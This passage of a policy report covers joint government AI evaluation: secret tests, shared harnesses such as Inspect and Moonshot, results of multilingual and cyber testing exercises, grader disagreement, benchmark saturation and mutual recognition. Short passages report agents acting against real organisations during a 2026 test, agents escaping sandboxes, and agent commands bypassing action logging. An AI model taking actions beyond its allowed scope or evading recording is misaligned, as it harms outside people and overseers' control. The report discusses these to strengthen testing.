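None of these methods lets the public judge whether the questions were sensible. An enclave can prove that a model passed a test even if half the answer key was wrong. The US government has been criticised on these grounds for not publishing its review framework. Semafor's *View* notes that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. It also partly defends the decision, saying the review is mainly meant to warn the government of what is coming, not to certify that a model is safe. That is reasonable as long as nobody presents the result as a safety certificate, but a partner asked to rely on the result needs more assurance.

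*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the threshold while keeping the method secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on things like the strength of encryption. Developers would know when to expect a review, and allies would know what a result meant. But a published threshold doesn't show that the government measured the model correctly.

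Disclosing a random sample of a test's questions would give outsiders something to check. If 20 of a test's 200 questions are faulty, reviewers who see 20 chosen at random have about an 89% chance of finding at least one faulty one. The reviewers must control the random choice, because a government picking its own examples would naturally pick good ones. The institute then has to replace any questions made public. For classified questions, the reviewers would need clearances, so the public would get a more independent opinion but still not see the evidence.

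A second cleared laboratory could repeat the whole test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It recommends giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision.

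An ally's laboratory might be a better check, since it answers to a different government. Britain could run an American test on the same model and report any difference in results to both governments. Having British experts write some of the questions would be even more useful, because rerunning a test repeats its faults. This is one of the stronger arguments for building secret tests jointly, though it depends on both governments having access to the model.

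Institutes can also publish a test after they stop using it, so that outsiders can examine the questions, find mistakes and judge how far to trust the same team's current tests. If the institutes publish the test's digital fingerprint before the first run, they can later prove that they haven't changed it. Publishing old tests would work well for the held-back questions in the multilingual refusal test, but not for nuclear or biological questions, which may be as dangerous in twenty years as they are now. For those, the partners could publish how many questions they replaced and how often the second laboratory disagreed.

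## Building the shared software and checking that it gives the same results everywhere

Rerunning a partner's test is a useful check only if both institutes can work out why their scores differ. The model may have behaved differently the second time, or one institute may have used an older version of the harness, a stricter grader, or a sandbox without a file the model needed. Partners can avoid many of these differences by using the same software, and can find most of the rest by comparing their records task by task.

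### How Inspect and Moonshot work

The guide to *Inspect*, UK AISI's harness, divides a test into three parts. The dataset is usually a table of prompts and correct answers. The solver is the series of steps that gets an answer from the model, and the scorer compares that answer with the correct one.

One of the guide's examples tests whether a model can keep track of what the people in a story know. In one item, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model must predict where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, then prompts it to criticise and improve that answer. A model also scores the final answer, because the answer may be a long explanation while the answer key contains only the word "pantry".

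A test of an agent also needs tools and a sandbox. In UK AISI's sample code for a hacking exercise, an agent has three attempts to find a hidden piece of text by running commands on an isolated computer. The scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains that text. The code sets the tools, scorer and sandbox separately, so a partner can replace one without rewriting the others.

Other teams can also add solvers and scorers in their own packages, so two governments could share Inspect while one keeps a sensitive elicitation recipe in a private package.

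METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, contributes code to Inspect and has built its own testing platform on it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A companion project to Inspect offers more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI has also published a set of sandboxes for Inspect and has helped US CAISI with them.

Singapore's Moonshot is open source too. It combines standard tests with tools for red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and has a web interface for testers who don't write code. Inspect is better suited to programmers building complicated agent tests, but Singapore has also run agents on Moonshot, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. The Network's guidance recommends both as examples without ranking them, and no published study appears to have compared their reliability.

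Partners who prefer different harnesses could agree on a common format for tasks and logs. To check the conversion, they could record 200 model answers and score them in both harnesses. Because the answers are the same, any rule-based scorer should give identical marks, and even one difference would reveal a fault.

A harness is only part of what an institute needs. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, describes five layers:

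| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Runs and scores the tests, using Inspect |
| Isolate | Contains the agent, with stronger barriers for riskier work |
| Connect | Records and controls researchers' use of outside AI models, including the cost |
| Run | Gives researchers their computers, data and computing power |
| Scale | Runs the largest open-weight models on supercomputers |

An institute can adopt one layer without the others. Partners would gain most from sharing the first two, because those affect scores directly. The other three depend more on each government's own suppliers and security rules. UK AISI describes the playbook as a snapshot of its current practice, so partners should expect to adapt it.

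### What a joint code base needs

Partners need to agree on one version of the software before each test, because Inspect changes often. UK AISI's changelog lists one fix that stops an agent's commands from bypassing the recording of its actions, and another that restores tasks that were missing when a program read the results. If one institute used a release from before these fixes and another used a later one, they could record the same behaviour differently.

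The partners should record the commit hash, a fingerprint that identifies an exact state of the code, as well as the release number, because an engineer may have altered the code locally. They need similar fingerprints for the test set, the sandbox and any outside software that the harness uses. If they find a serious fault partway through a test, they can correct it, but both partners must then rerun the affected tasks.

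Engineers from both governments should review every change to the shared code, to catch both ordinary mistakes and sabotage. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program used by many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after doing useful work for about two years and becoming a maintainer. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged releases but missing from the public code that a reviewer would normally read.

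Jia Tan had also signed those releases. A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the signer is honest. Two institutes could do better by each building the release from the reviewed code, comparing the fingerprints of their builds, and both signing the release if they match. This would expose anything one side had added during packaging, but not malicious code that both had missed in review.

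A new model may arrive before the partners finish approving a change to the software. Either partner should therefore be able to make an urgent correction to its own copy, provided it labels the results as coming from a modified version.

The sandbox needs particular care. In UK AISI's 2026 incident, agents acted against real organisations and people, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Partners should assume that an agent will use any connection it finds. They can block outside connections by default, monitor the agent from a separate system and keep someone on duty who can stop the run.

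At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a senior official and a technical lead decide together how strong a sandbox each test needs. A joint test should have a pair like this from each government, because an agent that escapes in one country could cause damage in the other. The partners should also try to break into each other's sandboxes before the first run. In July 2026, AISI described a similar exercise in which it used leading AI models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform.

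Tighter security can change the scores. If a task requires a file from the internet, an agent in a sealed sandbox will fail it however capable it is. The partners should copy such files into the sandbox in advance, then check that a person or a simple script can still complete the task.

### The Network's joint tests

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the Network's first exercise, a pilot in November 2024. The institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on whether it invented details missing from a text, and on its abilities in different languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the early exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

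The reports on the second and third exercises, published in February and July 2025, were fuller. Nine members, not including the United States, took part in each exercise. One part of the third exercise covered data leaks and fraud, and another covered cyber abilities.

| | Refusals, February 2025 | Leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Cyber, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Model A (closed) and Model B (open-weight) | Models E and F (both open-weight) |
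| Languages | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Average scores | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed | About 68% and 57% on easier tasks, 11% and 8% on harder ones |
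| Disagreement between human and automated graders | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | About 23% and 28% on average, for two graders | Not measured |

These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The institutes were more interested in how to run the tests than in the scores, and most of what they learned about that still applies.

The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran all ten languages on Moonshot. Japan and Australia then ran Japanese and Mandarin separately, in slightly different computing environments. Staff who knew each language checked the automated grader's marks.

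Some prompts had different meanings in different countries. Canadian staff translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers under Canadian law. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, so an answer that helped the user was harmless there. Partners should specify the country whose law and customs apply to each question, as well as the language.

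The report also shows why evaluators need to record exactly which model they tested. It gives the size of both models, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, as 20 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That fits Gemma 2, but the open-weight Mistral Large released in 2024 has 123 billion, so another institute couldn't be sure of repeating the test on the same model.

In the third exercise, Singapore ran the tasks on leaks and fraud, also on Moonshot. The agents used simulated tools, some of which didn't behave like the real ones. For example, agents tried the usual way of searching for one user's code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the simulated version didn't support it. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some low scores therefore reflected the tools or the models' limited skill rather than unsafe behaviour.

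The opposite happened in Farsi, where some scores made the models look safer than they were. Canadian evaluators found that agents often began a harmful task and then couldn't use the translated tools. The evaluators expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. A shared test should therefore record whether an agent refused a harmful task or tried it and failed.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* gives two different pass rates for Model A even in English, 57% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section, and doesn't explain the gap. The two teams may have treated unclear cases differently, since 89 passes would be 57% of 156 tasks but 60% of 148. The number of tasks is also slightly uncertain, because the report's list of sources adds up to 158. A shared results file with one line per task would let readers settle both points.

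The three institutes that ran the cyber tests, from Britain, the EU and Australia, agreed to start with the same settings, which were ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time. For the harder set of tasks they used code from US CAISI, although the United States isn't listed as a participant, which shows that a government can help improve a joint test without joining it.

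The choice of task set affected the scores far more than any setting did. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks, but mostly by repeating itself. UK AISI later found that higher limits raise measured capability, which suggests that this result doesn't hold for newer agents, so institutes should try several limits before choosing one for a joint test.

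Repeated attempts mattered more, because Model E passed on some attempts and failed on others in 39 of the 79 easier tasks, and Model F did so in 45. A joint test with one attempt per task would therefore show many differences between institutes that were due only to chance. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. The instructions for one task gave the name of a required file as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A more capable agent might have worked around these faults, so a fault in a shared environment can make a weaker model look worse than it is.

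The report is inconsistent about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In its statistical analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and not Model F, but the reverse appears in its key findings and in UK AISI's summary. The detailed results support the statistical analysis, so someone relying on the summary would adjust the wrong model. Before publication, each partner could ask an engineer who didn't write the report to check every main finding against the data.

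Smaller members can take part in these exercises without employing all the experts themselves. Australia, which had no AI safety institute in 2025, brought in researchers from its national science agency, a university and several private organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

The data-leak test by Singapore and South Korea was a follow-up between two members of the Network, which hasn't published a fourth exercise. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) explain that they examined routine work more closely because the third exercise had shown agents struggling with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them.

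In late 2024, the US and UK institutes began testing models together before release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They also reported results for older models, a practice worth copying. If both partners get the same score on a familiar model, a later difference on a new model is less likely to come from their equipment.

### When graders disagree

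Automated graders save time, but the exercises show that institutes can't yet rely on them alone. In the second exercise, automated and human graders disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal concerns but explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user.

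Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and the automated graders wrongly classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, some automated graders passed an agent that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as a failure. Across the nine languages, one grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

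The automated graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than human graders. Comparing their scores between languages could therefore exaggerate or hide a real difference.

How often a grader disagrees with people doesn't show how far off its score is. Suppose people would pass an agent on 40 of 100 tasks. A grader that wrongly passes 12 tasks and wrongly fails 3 gives a score of 49, while one that wrongly passes 8 and wrongly fails 7 gives a score of 41. Both disagree with people on 15 tasks. Partners should therefore publish how often a grader makes each kind of mistake in each language.

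In the third exercise, human annotators also disagreed about whether an agent could safely send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. No grader can judge such a task correctly until the partners decide on the right answer. They should settle these cases before seeing the results, so that neither can choose a rule because it favours a particular model.

### What the Network has agreed

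The Network turned some of these lessons into general principles in its February 2026 consensus document. NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said it reflected many of US CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. Besides the points on objectives, elicitation and uncertainty, UK AISI reports that the Network agreed evaluators should report each test separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures. Separate reporting helps joint work because an average could hide a disagreement between two institutes.

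*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which the Network published under its initials in July 2026, gives more practical guidance to outside evaluators who use existing tests. It says they should always score the answers they are comparing in the same way, but may sometimes vary how they obtain them. For example, an evaluator who wants to compare two models at their best can give each a prompt that suits it, then score both sets of answers by the same rules.

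Evaluators also shouldn't refine a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score. The guidance suggests trying ideas on two to five questions, refining the prompt on 70% to 80% of the set and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score. NAAIMES describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, and they leave few final questions in a small test. With 25 final questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so partners with only 100 questions might do better to refine their prompts on a separate public set.

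Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs from both the tested model and any automated grader, and record the model version, provider, settings and commit hash. The provider matters because companies may run the same model differently, for example by compressing it to save money or limiting how much text it can read. Evaluators should therefore compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large gap.

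This guidance would help two institutes run an ordinary question-and-answer test, but it doesn't cover tests of agents or of safeguards, including refusals, or explain how to build a test or interpret the result. The partners could use its advice on versions and logs for the multilingual refusal test and the cyber range, but both fall outside its scope, so they would have to write the rest of the guidance for those themselves.

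The February document left five questions open. Members hadn't settled how flexible report templates should be, how much of a method to publish, or whether every test needs an account of how the measured ability could cause harm. They also hadn't decided what to prioritise when money is short, or how to test a complete AI system, including the software around the model.

By July, three members had proposed answers to some of these questions, according to UK AISI. Canada wrote about what to share. France recommended starting with the decision that a test is meant to inform, then using quick, cheap tests to see whether a detailed one is worthwhile. Singapore recommended testing complete systems in realistic environments and scoring them with a combination of rules, automated graders and people. These are individual institutes' views, not agreed rules. The Network plans further guidance, especially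 on agents.

### Finding the cause of an eight-point gap

Suppose two institutes run the same 100 tasks on the same model, with one attempt at each. The first reports 62 passes and the second 54. If they treat the results as separate samples, the gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 14 points. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, so they might decide their results agree.

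But that calculation ignores the fact that both institutes used the same tasks. Most of the uncertainty in the separate scores comes from some tasks being harder than others, which affects both institutes equally. They can remove it by comparing the results task by task:

| | Second institute: pass | Second institute: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First institute: pass** | 52 | 10 |
| **First institute: fail** | 2 | 36 |

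The institutes got the same result on 88 tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 12, where one institute recorded 10 successes and the other recorded 2. The difference is still 8 points, but the margin of error is now about 7.

| Comparison | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Separate samples | 1.96 × √(62 × 38/100 + 54 × 46/100) ≈ 14 |
| Task by task | 1.96 × √(10 + 2 − 8²/100) ≈ 7 |

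If the set-ups were equivalent, each of the 12 tasks would be as likely to favour one institute as the other, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, so a difference in set-up is the more likely explanation, though not a certain one. If the institutes compared 20 models this way, they should expect about one such result by chance.

They can look for the cause in roughly this order, starting with the cheapest checks:

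1. **Grader.** Score both institutes' saved answers with the same grader. If the gap disappears, the model performed equally well and the institutes marked it differently.
2. **Records.** Read the full records of the 12 tasks, looking for missing files, failed tools, refusals and attempts that ran out of tokens.
3. **Software.** Compare the fingerprints of the harness, test set and sandbox.
4. **Model.** Confirm that both used the same version from the same provider, with the same safeguards.
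5. **Settings.** Compare the prompts, temperature, token limits and amount of reasoning allowed.
6. **Sandbox.** Have each institute run a simple script that opens every required file and uses every tool.
7. **Repeat runs.** Run the 100 tasks five times at each institute, then change one suspected cause at a time.

The records might show that seven of the ten tasks needed a download that the second institute's sandbox had blocked. The institute's engineers could copy the files into the sandbox and rerun all 100 tasks. Rerunning only the seven would be unfair, because the second institute would get another chance at tasks it had failed while keeping any passes that were due to luck.

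If the scores then match, the institutes still need to decide how much agreement is enough. About 12 in every 100 tasks come out differently by chance, so a comparison of 100 tasks can't rule out a real gap of up to 7 points. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 3 points. Before the test, the institutes should choose the largest gap they could tolerate, then include enough tasks to detect it.

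## Keeping tools current, accepting results and equipping other countries

Even if two institutes get matching scores, they can't use the same tasks for long because models improve. Once the leading models solve nearly every task, the test no longer distinguishes between them. Joint agreements and budgets often run for years, so partners have to plan for replacement tasks before they finish the first version.

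### How quickly a hard test runs out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. The hardest can take a specialist several days. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. That score is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

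Leaked questions probably don't explain the rise. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those, compared with 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in all four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 12 Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven were removed, leaving 43. A model could have solved a faulty problem and been marked wrong, so scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable. These errors occurred even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, so governments should expect similar errors in their own tests.

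Many tests last longer than Tier 4 did. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. Its saturation index is e<sup>−R²</sup>, where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. An index near 1 means that the test no longer separates the top models, and 29 of the benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more.

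That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated uncertainty. They used the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the top model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-ranked model scores 86%. Their method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives a saturation index of 0.86, which counts as high. Using all 400 questions would give 0.05, which counts as low. The ranking of benchmarks barely changes between the two methods, so the study is better evidence about which tests saturate first than about how many have done so.

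Larger tests and those written by experts held up better. Saturation was somewhat more common among older tests, affecting 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those under two, but this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 tests were private. Private questions are less likely to leak, but models can still get better at the subject being tested.

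A safety test can remain useful after it saturates. If every new model refuses 99% of harmful requests, the refusal test has served its purpose, and a version that is cheaper to run can still detect whether a later model refuses less often. By contrast, once every leading model completes all the attacks in a cyberattack test, governments know they have a problem but can't measure how fast it is growing.

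Epoch's next test shows one way to keep an evaluation current. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that no mathematician had solved, so there were no answers to leak, and software checked each proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Few safety subjects allow an equivalent test. A government can't safely invite models to solve open problems in making pathogens, for example.

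### What to hold back in the budget

Intergovernmental grants have no standard length, but a Eurostars project can run for 36 months, and Tier 4 stopped being a useful test in less than half that time. DualChem took about 20 months to appear, longer than Tier 4 remained useful. Partners should therefore set the difficulty of the tasks late in the project, or write some that no current model can solve.

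Suppose two governments want to use a 400-question test for three years. Each question costs £1,000 to write and check, and two full-time staff cost £200,000 a year in total. As with FrontierMath, 42% of the questions need repair, at £300 each. These prices are invented, but they show how much it matters how long the test lasts.

| Cost over three years | Test lasts three years | Test lasts 14 months |
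|---|---|---|
| First set of questions | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Replacement sets | None | £800,000 |
| Repairs | £50,000 | £150,000 |
| Staff | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| Total | £1,050,000 | £1,950,000 |
| Share left after paying for the first set | 62% | 79% |

On these figures, a government that spent its whole grant on the first version would have paid for less than half of what it needs. The partners could lower the cost by replacing only the questions that every model gets right. They should also decide at the start what will trigger a replacement. For example, they could order new questions when models from three developers score above 85%, since writing and checking the questions will take months.

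Each time the partners replace a set of test questions, new scores can no longer be compared directly with old ones. If last year's model scored 60% on the old questions and this year's scores 60% on harder ones, this year's model is better even though the scores are the same. The partners can avoid this problem by testing the same few models on both sets before they retire the old one. They need lasting access to those models, so at least some should be open-weight.

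### Two systems for accepting a partner's tests

Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's test results without repeating the tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run such a system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical by the OECD's methods and quality rules, the other participants must accept the data when they assess that chemical. Countries may still reach different conclusions about whether to allow the chemical.

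The system has two sets of rules. The Test Guidelines describe how to carry out each experiment, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice describe how to run the laboratory. According to the OECD, the principles cover the layout of storage areas, the calibration of equipment and the archiving of results. Each government inspects its own laboratories, and experts from other countries periodically check the quality of those inspections.

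OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its wider programme on chemical safety saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. Two-thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides. Companies introduced 11 new pesticides a year, and testing each one cost about €21.5 million. They sold each in an average of 3.5 regions. The OECD assumed that without the system, each further region would have rejected 35% of the data and required new tests:

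11 × €21.5 million × 35% × 2.5 further regions ≈ €207 million

The 35% figure comes from surveys of the industry that benefits. At 20%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, because governments rarely accept so much data from unfamiliar methods. The estimate includes €8.4 million in costs for OECD staff and national delegates but doesn't list the cost of inspecting laboratories. Even so, the system probably saves far more than it costs.

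The Common Criteria arrangement works similarly for the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory examines the product, and a national body issues a certificate that the other members accept. There are seven assurance levels. At the lowest, the laboratory mostly checks documents and runs simple tests, while at the highest, the developer must support its design with mathematical proofs.

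Members accept only lower-level certificates from one another. The 2014 arrangement covers certificates up to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. It also covers certificates that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for one type of product. The 2000 arrangement went up to level 4.

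The members lowered the limit because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable price. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* argues that recognition should rest on a level that all members can achieve. Higher levels depend more on an examiner's skill, so a certificate from one country may mean less than the same certificate from another. Some European agencies recognise higher levels among themselves because they have more experience of each other's work.

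Common Criteria's *News and Events* announced in August 2025 that Cyprus had joined as a "certificate consuming" participant, which accepts other members' certificates but issues none. A similar category for AI testing would let a small country use other members' results without paying for its own laboratory, though it would have little ability to check them.

### What AI evaluation lacks

| Condition | Chemical tests | Security products | AI evaluations |
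|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Yes | Yes | Partly, for simple automated tests |
| Outside checks on laboratories | Yes | Yes | No |
| An item that stays the same | Yes | Yes, for one version | Only if the developer fixes the version and settings |
| Similar results from different laboratories | Usually | At lower levels | Not reliably |
| A commitment to accept results | Binding | Up to the agreed limit | None |

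The Network has begun to meet the first condition, shared methods. Its July 2026 guidance builds on NIST's AI 800-2, and UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. Britain and Canada also want interoperable standards. But a government couldn't tell from shared methods alone whether a partner had followed them, as the Network's joint tests showed when the institutes' graders disagreed.

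Another recent standard, AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues describe it, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time, and control over their methods and how their results are presented. An inspector could check most of these conditions. No published scheme yet sends inspectors to government AI institutes, and starting one would probably do more for mutual recognition than another guidance document.

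Governments would also save less by accepting each other's AI test results than they do with chemicals. Running FrontierMath Erdős on one model costs at most $300 for each of its 68 problems, or $20,400 in total, while testing a pesticide costs about a thousand times as much. Repeating a cheap test is often worthwhile because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes. The stronger reason to accept each other's results is that a developer may not be willing to give ten institutes access to an unreleased model, and some of those institutes may not have the staff to test it.

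Governments could sensibly start with the multilingual refusal test, agreeing to accept each other's full records of a run while each judges for itself whether the model is safe. The agreement would cover one version of the model and expire after six months, or sooner if the developer changed the model's safeguards. Each partner could rerun a random tenth of the tasks as a check. Results from a cyber range depend much more on the testers' skill, so governments should treat them like evaluations at the higher Common Criteria levels and accept them only from partners whose work they know well.

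### What a country needs besides the code

Mutual recognition helps countries that already have results to exchange. Many other countries can download Inspect or Moonshot for free but can make little use of them because they lack computing power, access to models, trained staff or tests in their own languages.

Africa has about 18% of the world's population and an estimated 0.6% of its data centre capacity, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* Small evaluations may still be affordable. Adan and colleagues describe a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, that used about 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost about $60 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. But testing the largest open-weight models takes many such chips at once.

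Keeping access to computing and models is often harder than getting it. Adan and colleagues examined programmes that provide such access and found none that offered it long-term with automatic renewal. Amazon's research credits, for example, run in 12-month cycles. The team behind IrokoBench, a test covering 17 African languages, had to combine support from five short-term sources. An institute that relies on short-term support may test one model well and then be unable to test its successor.

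Free access to a company's models also leaves the company in control, because the company can withdraw it and usually lets evaluators see only the models' inputs and outputs. None of the five African projects that measured models' capabilities documented access before release, so their findings came too late to influence the decision to release.

Institutes need permanent staff to keep a tool running after the first project ends. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of computing power set aside for it. Another training course from a donor would partly duplicate what Kenya already has.

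Language is the hardest gap for outsiders to fill. Capital FM cites a 2025 study that found AI models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and just four of them consistently. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, 2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety tests, from "fully ready" to "foundational support needed". Partners could use a ranking like this to decide which languages they can write test questions in now and which ones they first have to pay to collect basic data for.

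Translating an English test is quicker, but *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies, concludes that translated tests often miss harms specific to a culture. For instance, a translated question about credit card fraud may be of little use in a country where most people pay by mobile phone.

African researchers have started to write their own tests. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) describes a competition run by the mobile industry body GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi. The 320 participants made more than 42,000 attempts to get a model to misbehave, and about one in ten became a validated test. A third of the tests are in Swahili. The organisers published no scores for particular models, so an institute with model access could usefully run the tests.

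### What recipients have received

Kenya is the best-documented case in the Network. In the second joint exercise, its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, which found differences of up to 31 percentage points between the two models. In the third, they wrote ten tasks on fraud and impersonation and the simulated tools for them. Kenyan staff co-authored both reports.

Adan and colleagues propose five conditions for sharing evaluation work fairly and apply them to Kenya's part in the third exercise:

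| Condition | Kenya's position |
|---|---|
| Leads a type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring | Partly met: it wrote tasks but didn't lead a strand or set the scoring |
| Gets models and computing directly | Not met: Singapore ran the tests |
| Has written access terms lasting several years | No published terms |
| Has tasks that reflect local risks and graders that work in its language | Partly met: the tasks did, but automated graders were among the least reliable in Kiswahili |
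| Can publish separately and keep using the tools | Partly met: its staff were co-authors, but no published right to reuse the tools |

Kenya therefore gained experience and credit, but there is no evidence that it gained the means to repeat the test. It could bring in researchers from universities and companies, as Australia did, but it would still need the computing power.

The AI summit in India in February 2026 promised help to many more countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* describes the Trusted AI Commons, a platform of tools, benchmarks and good practice that everyone can use and adapt. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations signed the declaration and that it contained no concrete commitments.

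Published sources up to November 2026 don't show what the Commons has delivered. Safety was no longer the summit's main theme. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift towards spreading and adopting AI, with American officials promoting exports of US chips, cloud services and models. A country could get computing power through these exports, but it would come from the same companies whose models the country might want to test.

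In October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa launched a centre for AI safety and standards, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. They plan to offer training and set up a laboratory to test AI systems under local conditions. For now, the centre is concentrating on the authority's internal operations, and any certification will have to wait until there are validated methods and qualified staff.

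### Whose priorities the tests serve

Critics argue that this kind of help leaves recipients working to other countries' priorities. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and the three joint exercises, and found that African participants often supplied data, language skills and tasks while others controlled the computing and decided what counted as harm. Teams that designed a test but didn't control the resources to run it were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is partly true by definition, because they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

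In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) objects to what AI safety institutes choose to test. The institutes concentrate on what powerful models could do, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. She argues that many Africans face more immediate harm from ordinary systems, such as credit scoring that excludes informal workers or medical translation that turns "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model could pass all the institutes' tests and still cause those harms.

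There are good replies to part of this criticism. Dangerous models can do harm outside the countries that test them, and a bank in Nairobi can suffer an AI cyberattack as easily as one in London. Orembo herself calls these concerns legitimate. The division of work also doesn't simply follow wealth. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises, and the published records don't show whether either country wanted a different role. Kenya's influence over the content grew between the second and third exercises. Open-source tools also let recipients use someone else's harness to run tests that no other institute wants, such as a test of medical translation.

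But these replies don't answer the complaint about control. A country can adapt an open harness only if it has staff and computing power that don't depend on the government or company that supplied it. So the form of the help matters as much as the amount. A provider can usually withdraw computing credits, while a grant lets the recipient choose its own supplier until the money runs out.

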